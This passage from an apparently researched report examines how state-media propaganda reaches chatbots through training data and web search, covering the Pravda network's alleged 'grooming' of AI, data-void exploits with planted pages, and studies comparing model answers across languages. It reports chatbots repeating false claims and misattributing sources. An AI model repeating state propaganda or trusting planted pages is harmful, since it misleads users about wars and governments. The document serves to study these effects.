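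The Russian outlets wrote in English about much more than Russia. Their distinctive topics include Edward Snowden's asylum and the Libyan civil war, while Ukraine's are mostly about Ukraine, such as the Donbas, the prime minister and the famine of the 1930s. Only 92 of the 1,476 English topics had at least ten statements from each side before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and only 55 did after it. In the national languages, 197 of 247 topics had that many from each side.

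On Crimea, the two sides often describe the same events in words that can't be reconciled:

| Subject | Russian state-controlled outlets | Ukrainian state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Crimea in 2014 | The peninsula "rejoined Russia" | "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula" |
| Naval clash in the Kerch Strait, 2018 | Ukrainian vessels "illegally traversed the Russian maritime border" | Russian ships "fired on and seized" vessels sailing from Odesa to Mariupol |
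| The bridge from Russia to Crimea | Technical details and construction milestones | A link to "illegally-annexed" territory |
| The Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body | An organization accused of extremism and banned | Legitimate representatives living under occupation |

The researchers also gave the statements to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the countries' names removed from the sources, and it also reported two incompatible accounts. But these accounts share more facts than their tone suggests. On the Kerch Strait clash, the Russian side counts "over 20" captured sailors and the Ukrainian side counts 24. Both say Russia took three ships. They disagree about whose waters the ships were in, which depends on who owns Crimea.

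For a reader worried about Russian propaganda, English was worse here than the national languages. Russian outlets supplied 82% of the English statements about the clash, compared with 52% of those in the national languages. On the 2014 referendum, their share was at least 95% in English and 65% in the national languages.

That comparison makes the national languages look better than they should, though. The researchers analyzed fewer than two Russian-language articles for every Ukrainian-language one, but their full collection has 6.22 million Russian state media pages in languages other than English and only about 80,000 from controlled Ukrainian outlets. A model trained on everything would be exposed to the full imbalance. The Ukrainian-language articles in the comparison also come from only two official newspapers, one belonging to the government and the other to parliament. The researchers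 left out Ukraine's independent public media, which account for three-quarters of its state media pages in languages other than English, because they were comparing only controlled outlets.

### What "controlled" covers

The United States is the largest source of state-controlled English pages in WorldStateMedia. Of its 15.7 million English state media pages, 58.3%, or about 9.2 million, come from outlets labeled as controlled, compared with 8.26 million for Russia. The US outlets include Voice of America, which few people would think of on hearing that controlled outlets dominate English state media.

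The American pages count as state-controlled because Li and colleagues apply State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year, and 2025 was the year the monitor stopped classifying Voice of America's parent agency as independent. With the 2024 labels, all of these pages would count as independent. In support of the change, the monitor's profile of the agency cites an NPR report that an agency executive urged editors of the Persian service not to book guests who might criticize President Trump. But this happened under the current administration, and most of the pages are older. The profile also now limits the label to broadcasters that the government runs itself. Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia, which are separate corporations funded by government grants, need their own assessments. Li and colleagues' table puts them all under one label, so some of the Uyghur pages counted as state-controlled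 may be Radio Free Asia's reporting on the camps in Xinjiang.

Li and colleagues checked how much the date of the labels matters by repeating the English count with the monitor's 2022 labels. The controlled share then rises from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%. A large rise under both sets of labels would be expected if the main cause was independent broadcasters leaving the collection.

Results for other languages may be more sensitive to how outlets are classified. State Media Monitor's *The World's State and Public Media Database* (2026) records 45 changes of category in its latest edition. Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, went from controlled to independent, so much of what the audit counts as controlled text in Spanish would now count as independent. Nine Hungarian outlets left the list after a change of government in April 2026. Xinhua went from "state controlled" to "captured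 public", but Li and colleagues count both categories as controlled, and the Chinese Communist Party controls the agency as directly as before.

Al Jazeera is a harder case because its label may mislead even though it hasn't changed. According to State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)*, Qatar's emir owns the network, a member of the ruling family chairs it, and outside estimates put the state's share of its funding above 90%. Al Jazeera denies that the government owns or controls it. According to the profile, the English channel has won praise for its field reporting and investigations, but coverage of Qatar's own rulers is effectively off limits. The profile also cites a 2021 study which found that unwritten rules favoring the government's line shape the Arabic channel, while the English channel has its own guidelines to protect its independence. A model that relied on Al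 Jazeera to judge Qatar's foreign policy would be likely to misjudge it. The label is a much weaker reason to distrust the network's coverage of a battle in eastern Ukraine, where Qatar isn't fighting.

The label also covers a lot of text that isn't political. The sample articles that Li and colleagues print include a Qatari newspaper's report on an FA Cup draw and a South African site's item about an Afrobeats album, and both sites count as controlled. Counting pages by owner gives a rough upper limit on how much official propaganda the outlets' own websites contain, but it doesn't measure how much of that text is about a war or how much is false.

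### Staying in English

Learning about foreign wars from English sources alone would not shield a model from state propaganda, because governments also write in English to reach foreign readers. In WorldStateMedia, Russia, China and Qatar each have more state media pages in English than in all other languages combined. State-controlled outlets still make up a smaller share of all pages in English, about 0.2%, than in Arabic (4.4%) or Russian (0.9%).

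Duplicate pages inflate the English counts. If removing duplicates cut each country's English pages at the average rate, Russia would have about 2.2 million English pages, fewer than its roughly six million in other languages. China would have about 625,000 in English and 400,000 in other languages. So the English-first pattern holds for China, while Russia publishes on a large scale for readers both at home and abroad.

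This foreign-targeted text may also be more persuasive. When Li and colleagues gave models state media to read before answering questions about disputed territories, the English articles pulled the answers further toward the publishing country's claims than articles in other languages did. When FDD asked Claude in English for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited the Pravda network, a set of sites that pass off Russian government stories as independent news.

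Restricting a model to English sources would also remove many of those that could correct such a story. WorldStateMedia contains roughly 255,000 non-English pages from Ukraine's independent public media, and about 3,400 in English. A developer who kept only the English pages would discard nearly all of that journalism but keep the English pages of RT, TASS and Sputnik.

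## The case that the choice of sources matters more than the language

English-language news includes both RT and Reuters, and Russian-language news includes both TASS and Mediazona. Adding or dropping a whole language therefore adds or drops good and bad sources together. On the third view, accuracy depends on which documents a model gets and how it treats them, and a document's language is only a rough guide to either. An answer about a war can be wrong because nobody has published a reliable account, because the search software picked the wrong pages, or because the model relied on the less accurate of two conflicting pages.

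If the choice of sources matters more than the language, chatbots working in one language should do well on some questions about a war and badly on others, depending on what journalists have published. Changing the query language should make little difference if the search finds the same pages.

### Data voids and grooming

Much of the evidence concerns the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, which counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, or roughly 10,000 a day. Pulse-Z cites a lower count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. Even the lower 2024 count is far more than any normal newsroom produces.

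NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, argued in March 2025 that the Pravda network's real target is AI. By its account, propagandists flood the web so that their stories end up in training text or in the search results that chatbots read, a practice known as grooming. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots with false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real response in the rest, according to Gizmodo, and seven of the ten linked to Pravda articles.

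The rival account depends on data voids, which are topics on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. Anyone who searches for such a topic gets whatever else there is, so one false article can dominate the results without a flood of others, even if its author never thought about chatbots.

If millions of articles have swayed the chatbots generally, Pravda links should turn up in answers to all sorts of questions about the war, whereas if data voids are to blame, the links should appear mainly where nobody else has written about the claim. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) with 13 English questions. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned falsehoods that major outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They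 put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers in total.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions, 20 to the obscure ones, and none to questions about widely debunked falsehoods. That fits the data void account. The gap between 5% and NewsGuard's 33.55% is probably due largely to differences in the questions and scoring. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, choosing obscure ones, and grouping answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it.

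The study is weaker evidence than its 416 answers make it seem. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which must have cited the network in almost a third of its 104 answers, while the other three chatbots rarely cited it. Two-thirds of the false answers came from Gemini. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers must have another explanation. Alyukov and colleagues concede that the chatbots may have made some of them up.

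Counting links also can't detect grooming through training, since a model can repeat what it learned in training without linking to anything. The study therefore provides good evidence about retrieval but little about training.

Both accounts can be true. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, points out that propaganda does best on obscure topics, so the findings don't contradict NewsGuard's. Someone can also exploit a void on purpose, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) reports that a single planted web page can be enough to do this. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda works this way, because it translates pro-Kremlin stories in bulk whether or not Western media have covered them. But their objection concerns the network's intentions, and a void does the same damage to an answer no matter who fills it.

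The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. If flooding is the problem, the obvious response is to block the sites. Microsoft seems to have tried this, with mixed results. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's sites in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. In a later NewsGuard test, Copilot was one of six chatbots that repeated as fact a fabricated story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The fake included AI-generated audio (Euronews, 2025).

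If voids are the problem, someone has to publish the missing reporting, and there is some evidence that this works. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* describes a test of four models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. According to its abstract, the models correctly rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked and 76% of the others. They repeated a falsehood in only 3% of all answers, but another 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true. The models also tended to echo the wording of the published corrections, which suggests that they had learned from those corrections in training. The gap between the two rejection rates fits Morgan Wack's finding about scarce reliable sources. But fact-checkers tend to pick stories that are already spreading, which other journalists also write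 about, so some of the 17-point gap may come from the extra coverage.

### The same article in three languages

The second prediction concerns the query language. *Talking points*, an ISD report (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek with questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source tied to the Russian state. The rate hardly varied with language, from 9 of 60 answers each in French and German to 12 of 60 each in Spanish and Italian, a difference that could easily be chance.

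The wording of the question mattered more. The chatbots cited a Russian state source in response to 11% of neutral questions, 18% of questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% of requests for material to support such a view. They cited these sources most often on Ukrainian conscription and least often on refugees. When researchers asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited the same English RT article each time. The article was on an Azerbaijani website that had reposted it, so a filter that blocked only RT's own site would have missed it.

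This is good evidence that European users get much the same sources whichever of these five languages they use. It is weaker evidence that language doesn't matter in general, because the test left out Russian and Ukrainian, the languages of the countries at war. Maristany de las Casas also notes that the Russian sources cited in Spanish and Italian answers were mostly in English. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network, which suggests that its links appear in answers to ordinary questions less often than the grooming account would predict.

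### Fifteen fresh falsehoods

NPR and NewsGuard tested more recent chatbots on such stories in English and published the results in August 2026. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They asked the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States all 30 questions, and on average the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

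In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse with a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counted mixed answers like this as failures. Google objected that many supposed failures contained useful context and that few people ask such questions.

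NPR also typed the questions into ordinary search engines. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though NPR counted a page of search results as a pass if just one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most of them. All these products were answering English questions from much the same web, so language can't explain the differences between them. The differences more likely come from how each product selects pages and how its model uses them.

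Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, so the sources may have misled it. But a data void, where only state outlets have covered a story, would produce the same pattern, because a chatbot would be more likely both to cite those outlets and to get the story wrong. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give Claude the same question with and without the state-aligned pages.

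### What the 35% figure measures

In May 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots cite state-controlled media in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. The figure comes from a report by Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, and spread through a Bloomberg story that The Star ran as *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI co-founder Campbell Brown used to run news partnerships at Meta.

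Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers 3,136 questions put to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Across all topics, about 15% of answers cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. The 35% figure applies only to foreign policy, where the rate was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. That implies an average of roughly 22% for the other two if each chatbot answered the same questions. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI judges, which it adjusted to reach 86% agreement with a panel of experts. The grades for bias are therefore quite open to dispute, but there is less room to dispute whether an answer links to a state outlet such as China's *Global Times*.

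Other counts give very different figures, largely because they count different things.

| Count | Questions | Sources counted | Answers citing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDD | Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | State-aligned outlets, including Al Jazeera | 57% |
| Forum AI | Foreign policy | Foreign state-controlled outlets | 35% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine | Russian state media and sites tied to the Russian state | 18% |
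| Alyukov and colleagues | Known Russian falsehoods | The Pravda network only | 8% |

The harm from citing *Global Times* depends on the question. In one of Forum AI's examples, Claude cited it when asked what form of government the United States has, which can't have done much harm. ChatGPT's citation of the same newspaper on the Uyghur genocide could have done a great deal.

Forum AI's other results show that a model can cite respectable sources and still get its facts wrong. Claude had the best average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained a factual error. ChatGPT, which cited state-controlled outlets most often, had the lowest error rate at about 9%, compared with 25% for Gemini and 43% for Grok. These rates cover every topic, including stock prices and childcare costs, so they don't prove that ChatGPT was the most accurate on wars.

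Some developers already select text by source. The Latvian company Tilde removed sites on disinformation blacklists from the training text of its TildeOpen model, whatever the sites' language. It also removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). But Tilde also filtered its Russian text by topic, so it evidently didn't think a list of bad sites was enough. Chatbots that search the web often lack even such a list. The EU banned RT and Sputnik in 2022, yet most chatbots still give users access to sanctioned Russian state media, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation reported in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

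### Government first, unless someone repeats the claim

A model given several documents still has to choose which to rely on. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied how 13 open models make this choice. Each model received two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and answered a multiple-choice question about it. The people, places and sources were all invented, so the models could not have learned the answers or the sources' reputations in training.

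They first measured the probability the model gave to answer A when neither table had a source. Then they attributed the tables to different sources and measured it again:

preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when A is attributed to a government agency and answer B to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. By this measure, the models as a group ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

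Repetition could overturn this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, every model switched to the social media version. The average shift was 30 points when both copies came from the same user and 34 when they came from different users. But when a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only six points and the models still favored the government's version. The models were responding mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

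Trusting newspapers over anonymous accounts is often sensible in a country with a free press, but it is much riskier where the government controls the newspapers. Suppose Arland's defense ministry announces that its forces hit a barracks in Belland, six Arlandic newspapers reprint the announcement, and a resident posts that the building was a school. The models give the most weight to sources with labels like the ministry's and the newspapers', and they give extra weight to repeated claims. Both habits favor the ministry, although all seven documents contain a single claim from a single office. If forty residents each posted their own account, a program that merged the accounts into one summary with forty names might remove most of their influence.

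The experiment didn't include state-controlled newspapers, so this is an inference from its results. A real model may have learned that Xinhua belongs to the Chinese state and give it less weight. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can be captured and individuals are sometimes more credible than the official account.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough, so the researchers retrained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They showed it pairs of conflicting tables, with one table in each pair repeated, and trained it to give the same probabilities the original model gave when each table appeared once. The training also kept its answers to ordinary conflicts close to the original's. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when the choice was between a government table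 and one with no source, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government table.

That correction would help with copied propaganda, but not with misplaced trust in officials. In the test of government against social media, the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. In the example above, a corrected model would give the six reprints less weight, but it might favor the ministry over the resident even more.

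There are other reasons for caution. The experiments were entirely in English, with newspaper names modeled on American ones, and another language might produce a different ranking. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Deleting the second table would also have worked in the experiment, but copies are harder to identify in real news. An agency's text comes back reworded and translated, and two similar articles may be the work of two reporters who each went to the scene.

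### The developer's country

A Chinese chatbot that answers in Chinese differs from an American one that answers in English in at least two ways: developer and language. Separating their effects requires comparing different developers' models in the same language, and the same model in different languages. Chang, Weener and colleagues made some comparisons of both kinds in March 2025 for *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025). They asked DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Grok and the French company Mistral's model to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable).

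In English, DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin higher than the Western models did. But it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest of all countries. Mistral's model rated Macron no higher than the other models did. A model's home country therefore had some effect on its ratings but didn't fully determine them. Language also had an effect. DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favorably in Chinese than in English, and GPT-4o's ratings varied across languages in much the same way, although it rated Xi far lower. These ratings are opinions, so they don't measure accuracy.

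A developer can influence a model's answers through its training text and through rules about what it may output. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, its written reasoning included a reminder to avoid commenting on domestic policies. The answer then included the sentence "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". Better sources wouldn't fix an answer like that, which limits the argument that sources are what matters.

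NewsGuard's August 2026 audit found a similar mixture. It tested seven Chinese chatbots and ten Western ones on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) gives failure rates of 53% for the Chinese chatbots and 24% for the Western ones. But NewsGuard counted refusals as failures, and the Chinese chatbots refused to answer 24% of the time, against 0.5% for the Western ones. The Chinese chatbots failed on about 38% of the questions they answered, and the Western ones on about 24%. Refusals therefore account for about half of the gap. The rest may partly reflect sources, since the Chinese models relied more on Chinese state media. In one case, DeepSeek falsely stated that China had blockaded four Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025.

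### How language still decides what a search finds

The best counterargument is that a model can only choose among the documents its search finds, and the search depends heavily on language. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a two-week audit of six chatbots in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports from six regional services. Average accuracy was 88.9% to 91.3% for five services, including Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but only 79.3% for Hindi.

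The chatbots could read Hindi well. When they found the right article, they almost always answered correctly, whatever the language. Over 70% of errors occurred because the search found nothing suitable or found a different article on the same subject. For Hindi questions, the other article was often in English, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10%, a figure from an English industry website, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%.

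This result partly supports both sides. The immediate cause of the errors was the choice of document, which fits the view that sources matter more, but the chatbots missed the right document because it was in Hindi. A data void can also exist in one language and not in another, as with the conspiracy theory that only a Turkish source had debunked.

The audit also suggests that the problem is smaller for some of the languages that matter most in current wars, since Russian and Arabic did about as well as English. But the questions covered the day's general news and came from the BBC, which is unusually easy to find. The researchers also scored the BBC's version as correct, so the 10% for sailors may be a defensible figure from another source. A village newspaper near the front line is a harder test, and a developer who prefers to pick trusted outlets by hand would need someone who can read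 it and knows who owns it.

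## Does state media in training data change what models say?

When a model answers from its training data, it doesn't link to sources, so researchers have to infer whether text written for a government affected the answer. Waight and colleagues tried to do this in six linked studies, which *Nature* published in May 2026. They looked for Chinese state-coordinated text in training data, tested whether commercial models had memorized it, and trained a small model on it to see whether its answers changed. They then compared commercial models' answers in different languages, first about China and then about 37 other countries.

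### Government wording in open training data

The researchers searched CulturaX for wording from two collections of state-coordinated text. CulturaX is an open training set derived from Common Crawl and contains about 189 million Chinese documents. One collection holds 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that party and commercial newspapers appear to have printed on instructions from the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

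A program split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and scored each pair of documents from 0 (no sequences in common) to 1 (all in common). The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 400 different sequences each must share at least 80 to match, since 80 / √(400 × 400) = 0.2. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 85.6% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other judged that this was true of 94.8%.

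The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the documents searched. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the same rate, but for documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Official wording is therefore much more common in the text from which a model learns about Chinese politics than in the documents overall.

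Most matches shared only some passages with a state article, often on a page that combined material from several places. The ten sites with the most matches included party and government outlets, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Official phrases spread widely in China, and people repeat them without necessarily arguing for anything. The 1.64% is therefore the share of documents that contain a substantial amount of the government's wording, not the share that defend the government. It may also understate state influence, because the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese government scripts or approves.

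The researchers also report that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because they counted copies of state text anywhere on the web but counted Wikipedia only on its own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

### Why 1.64% and 0.2% can both be right

Reposting accounts for much of the gap between this 1.64% and the 0.2% that Li and colleagues counted on state media sites. Only 12.2% of the matched documents were on a known government or news site, and 12.2% of 1.64% is 0.2%.

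That agreement is partly luck, because the two groups counted different things. The 12.2% includes government departments and commercial news sites, which Li and colleagues left out. They in turn counted every page on a state outlet's site, including its soccer reports. They also used FineWeb-2, which draws on different snapshots of the web and filters them differently. The share of Chinese text that looks official depends heavily on the definition:

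| What counts | Training set | Share of Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on state media sites | FineWeb-2 | 0.2% |
| Documents that share wording with state-coordinated articles | CulturaX | 1.64% |
| Pages on Chinese government and court sites | CulturaX | 1.65% |
| Pages on any known government or mainland news site | CulturaX | 7.64% |

Matching text is the better way to estimate how much of the government's wording a model learns, since a model learns the same words from a reposted article as from the original. But multiplying the state media shares of other languages by eight would be a mistake, because China's government sends scripts to newspapers it doesn't own, and a government that relies on its own broadcasters may have far fewer copies of its text in other outlets.

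### Memorized slogans

The developers of commercial models could have removed this text before training, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and 993 that were typical of the other text. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five OpenAI and Anthropic models and compared each model's ending with the real one. A phrase counted as memorized if less than about 40% of the characters had to change to turn the model's ending into the real one.

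The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. A model might guess the ending of a predictable political slogan without having learned it, so the researchers looked up how each opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million documents. Of the ordinary phrases, many of them website disclaimers, 44% had only one ending in the sample, compared with 6.5% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. With a stricter limit of 20%, about half the memorized phrases still qualified.

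This is good evidence that the text was in the training data of commercial models. It doesn't show how much was there, because the researchers chose phrases that recur often. A model that can finish a party slogan may also criticize the party when asked about it.

### One model, three kinds of Chinese text

To find out whether such text changes answers, the researchers ran an experiment with Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training included very little Chinese. They trained three copies of it further, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

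- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from Chinese newspapers, also under state control, with similar topics, dates and lengths
- random web pages of similar length, without any that shared much wording with state-coordinated text

If any Chinese text makes a model more favorable to China, the random web pages should too. If Chinese political news in general has this effect, the unscripted articles should have it too. Any further effect of the scripted articles would be evidence that the scripting itself matters.

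Each copy processed 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They gave each version the same brief instruction-following training, mostly in English, and then asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 model without the extra Chinese text. The score is the share of answers judged more favorable, so 50% would mean no change.

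After the first 6,400 scripted examples, at most about 3.3 million tokens, the new answer was more favorable almost 80% of the time. The unscripted articles and the web pages also raised the score, but by less. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after all 64,000 examples show how large the differences could be:

| Extra training text | Answer, translated and shortened |
|---|---|
| None | China is an autocratic country |
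| Scripted articles | China is not autocratic but a democratic country |
| Unscripted articles | China is not autocratic, and its system is a hybrid |
| Web pages | China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |

The results were less clear-cut when the models were asked whether Chinese local elections are fair. The model without extra text called them fair "to a certain extent", and the one trained on scripted articles called them fair without qualification. The one trained on unscripted articles, which also came from state-controlled newspapers, cited "many unfair regulations". The one trained on web pages misleadingly described China's electoral system as multi-party. These are single answers, but they show that removing official text doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

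The researchers also asked the scripted-text model the China questions in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean, in line with how many written tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less. Propaganda in one language can therefore affect users of another, but this experiment suggests that much of the effect stays in the original language or in languages with a similar script.

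The experiment exaggerates the effect of state text because a model gives extra weight to whatever it learned last, which here was the state text. The researchers advise caution for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. A commercial developer would mix the same articles into trillions of other tokens. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the instruction training into Chinese, so later training in the right language can offset some of it. The researchers matched scripted and unscripted articles only roughly, using topics as broad as "business and finance". But they got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, and the experiment remains the paper's best evidence that state text can shift what models say.

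### The same question in Chinese and English

Nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT or Claude without state media, but researchers can compare the models' answers in different languages. If training on Chinese state text mainly affects answers in Chinese, commercial models should be more favorable to China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, by asking 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into the same language so that the nine research assistants comparing them couldn't tell which was originally in Chinese. The assistants picked the Chinese answer as more favorable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for the other questions.

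An extended test covered four models and 828 questions about six countries, with an AI model as the judge. The Chinese-language answer was more favorable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the more capable model had the higher percentage. Greater capability evidently doesn't remove the problem automatically, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

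These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was kinder, not how much kinder it was. A model whose Chinese answers are always very slightly kinder than its English ones would score 100%. A model with far worse answers could score lower. Suppose it denies a documented atrocity in 60% of its Chinese answers, and the rest are no different from its English ones. The judge would pick at random between the matching answers, so the model would score 60% + 20% = 80%.

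The team repeated the test with questions people had actually typed, since researchers' questions may not resemble real ones. They took 822 Chinese prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models were again more favorable in Chinese, so the effect reaches real users. But only about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations concerned Chinese politics. In a hand-checked sample of those, about half were requests to write something, such as a school essay, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion.

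### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. Each country's media are therefore likely to dominate the text in that language about its politics. The researchers asked the same four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom scores.

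The less free a country's press, the more often models answered more favorably in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, the languages differed little or the English answer was more favorable. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom and with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. It also held with Chinese, except for Claude Sonnet. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the pattern generally disappeared, so it is unlikely that the models are simply more positive about everything in Turkmen or Vietnamese.

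The evidence is still a correlation, and only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories for press freedom, where the evidence matters most. Four of those ten are in Central Asia, where the national languages have relatively little text on the web, so it is hard to separate the effects of scarce text from those of low press freedom. The pattern was also much weaker for questions about political leaders, particularly in Claude's answers.

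All these models were old by the time the paper appeared, so Waight and colleagues reran the memorization, Chinese-English and cross-country tests on newer ones and put the results on a companion website. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, showed the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries, and Good Authority reports that the findings "hold steady". The effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to early chatbots. But the new tests, like the old ones, compare languages, so they don't show how much state text contributed to the gap in the newer models.

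### Patriotism, developers and the choice of English

People often write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, even without state propaganda, but this probably doesn't fully explain why models describe some countries more favorably in those countries' own languages. If it did, models should also be more favorable to Denmark in Danish and to Norway in Norwegian, and they generally aren't. The gap between scripted and unscripted articles in the Llama experiment also suggests that something else contributes.

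However, these findings could reflect censorship as well as propaganda. A government can shift the balance of text by publishing praise or by deleting criticism, and Waight and colleagues count both as state media control. The distinction matters for fixing the problem because developers can remove scripted articles from the training data but can't add criticism that people were too afraid to write.

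Developers' later training is harder to rule out. In the Llama experiment, every version had the same instruction training, so that training can't explain the differences between them. With commercial models, nobody outside the company knows how much of the later training was in each language. American companies have no obvious reason to make their models describe Turkmenistan's government more favorably in Turkmen, but they could do so by accident. If they train a model mostly in English to discuss governments critically, that training might carry over poorly to Turkmen.

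The developer can also influence answers more than language does. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favorable to China for 99% of the prompts, in both English and Chinese. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of company policy, since DeepSeek probably also learned from a different mix of text.

A model may also treat the language of the question as a clue to what the user wants to hear. That would explain why the shift is specific to the country whose language the user writes in. It would explain the link with press freedom only if models also expected people in censored countries to prefer praise of their governments. Asking in English while stating that the user lives in Turkmenistan would help separate this explanation from the influence of state media in training data. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each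 of their studies could have an explanation other than state media, and they rely on the combined evidence. That evidence reasonably supports the claim that state text has some influence, but it doesn't yield an estimate of how large the influence is in any commercial model.

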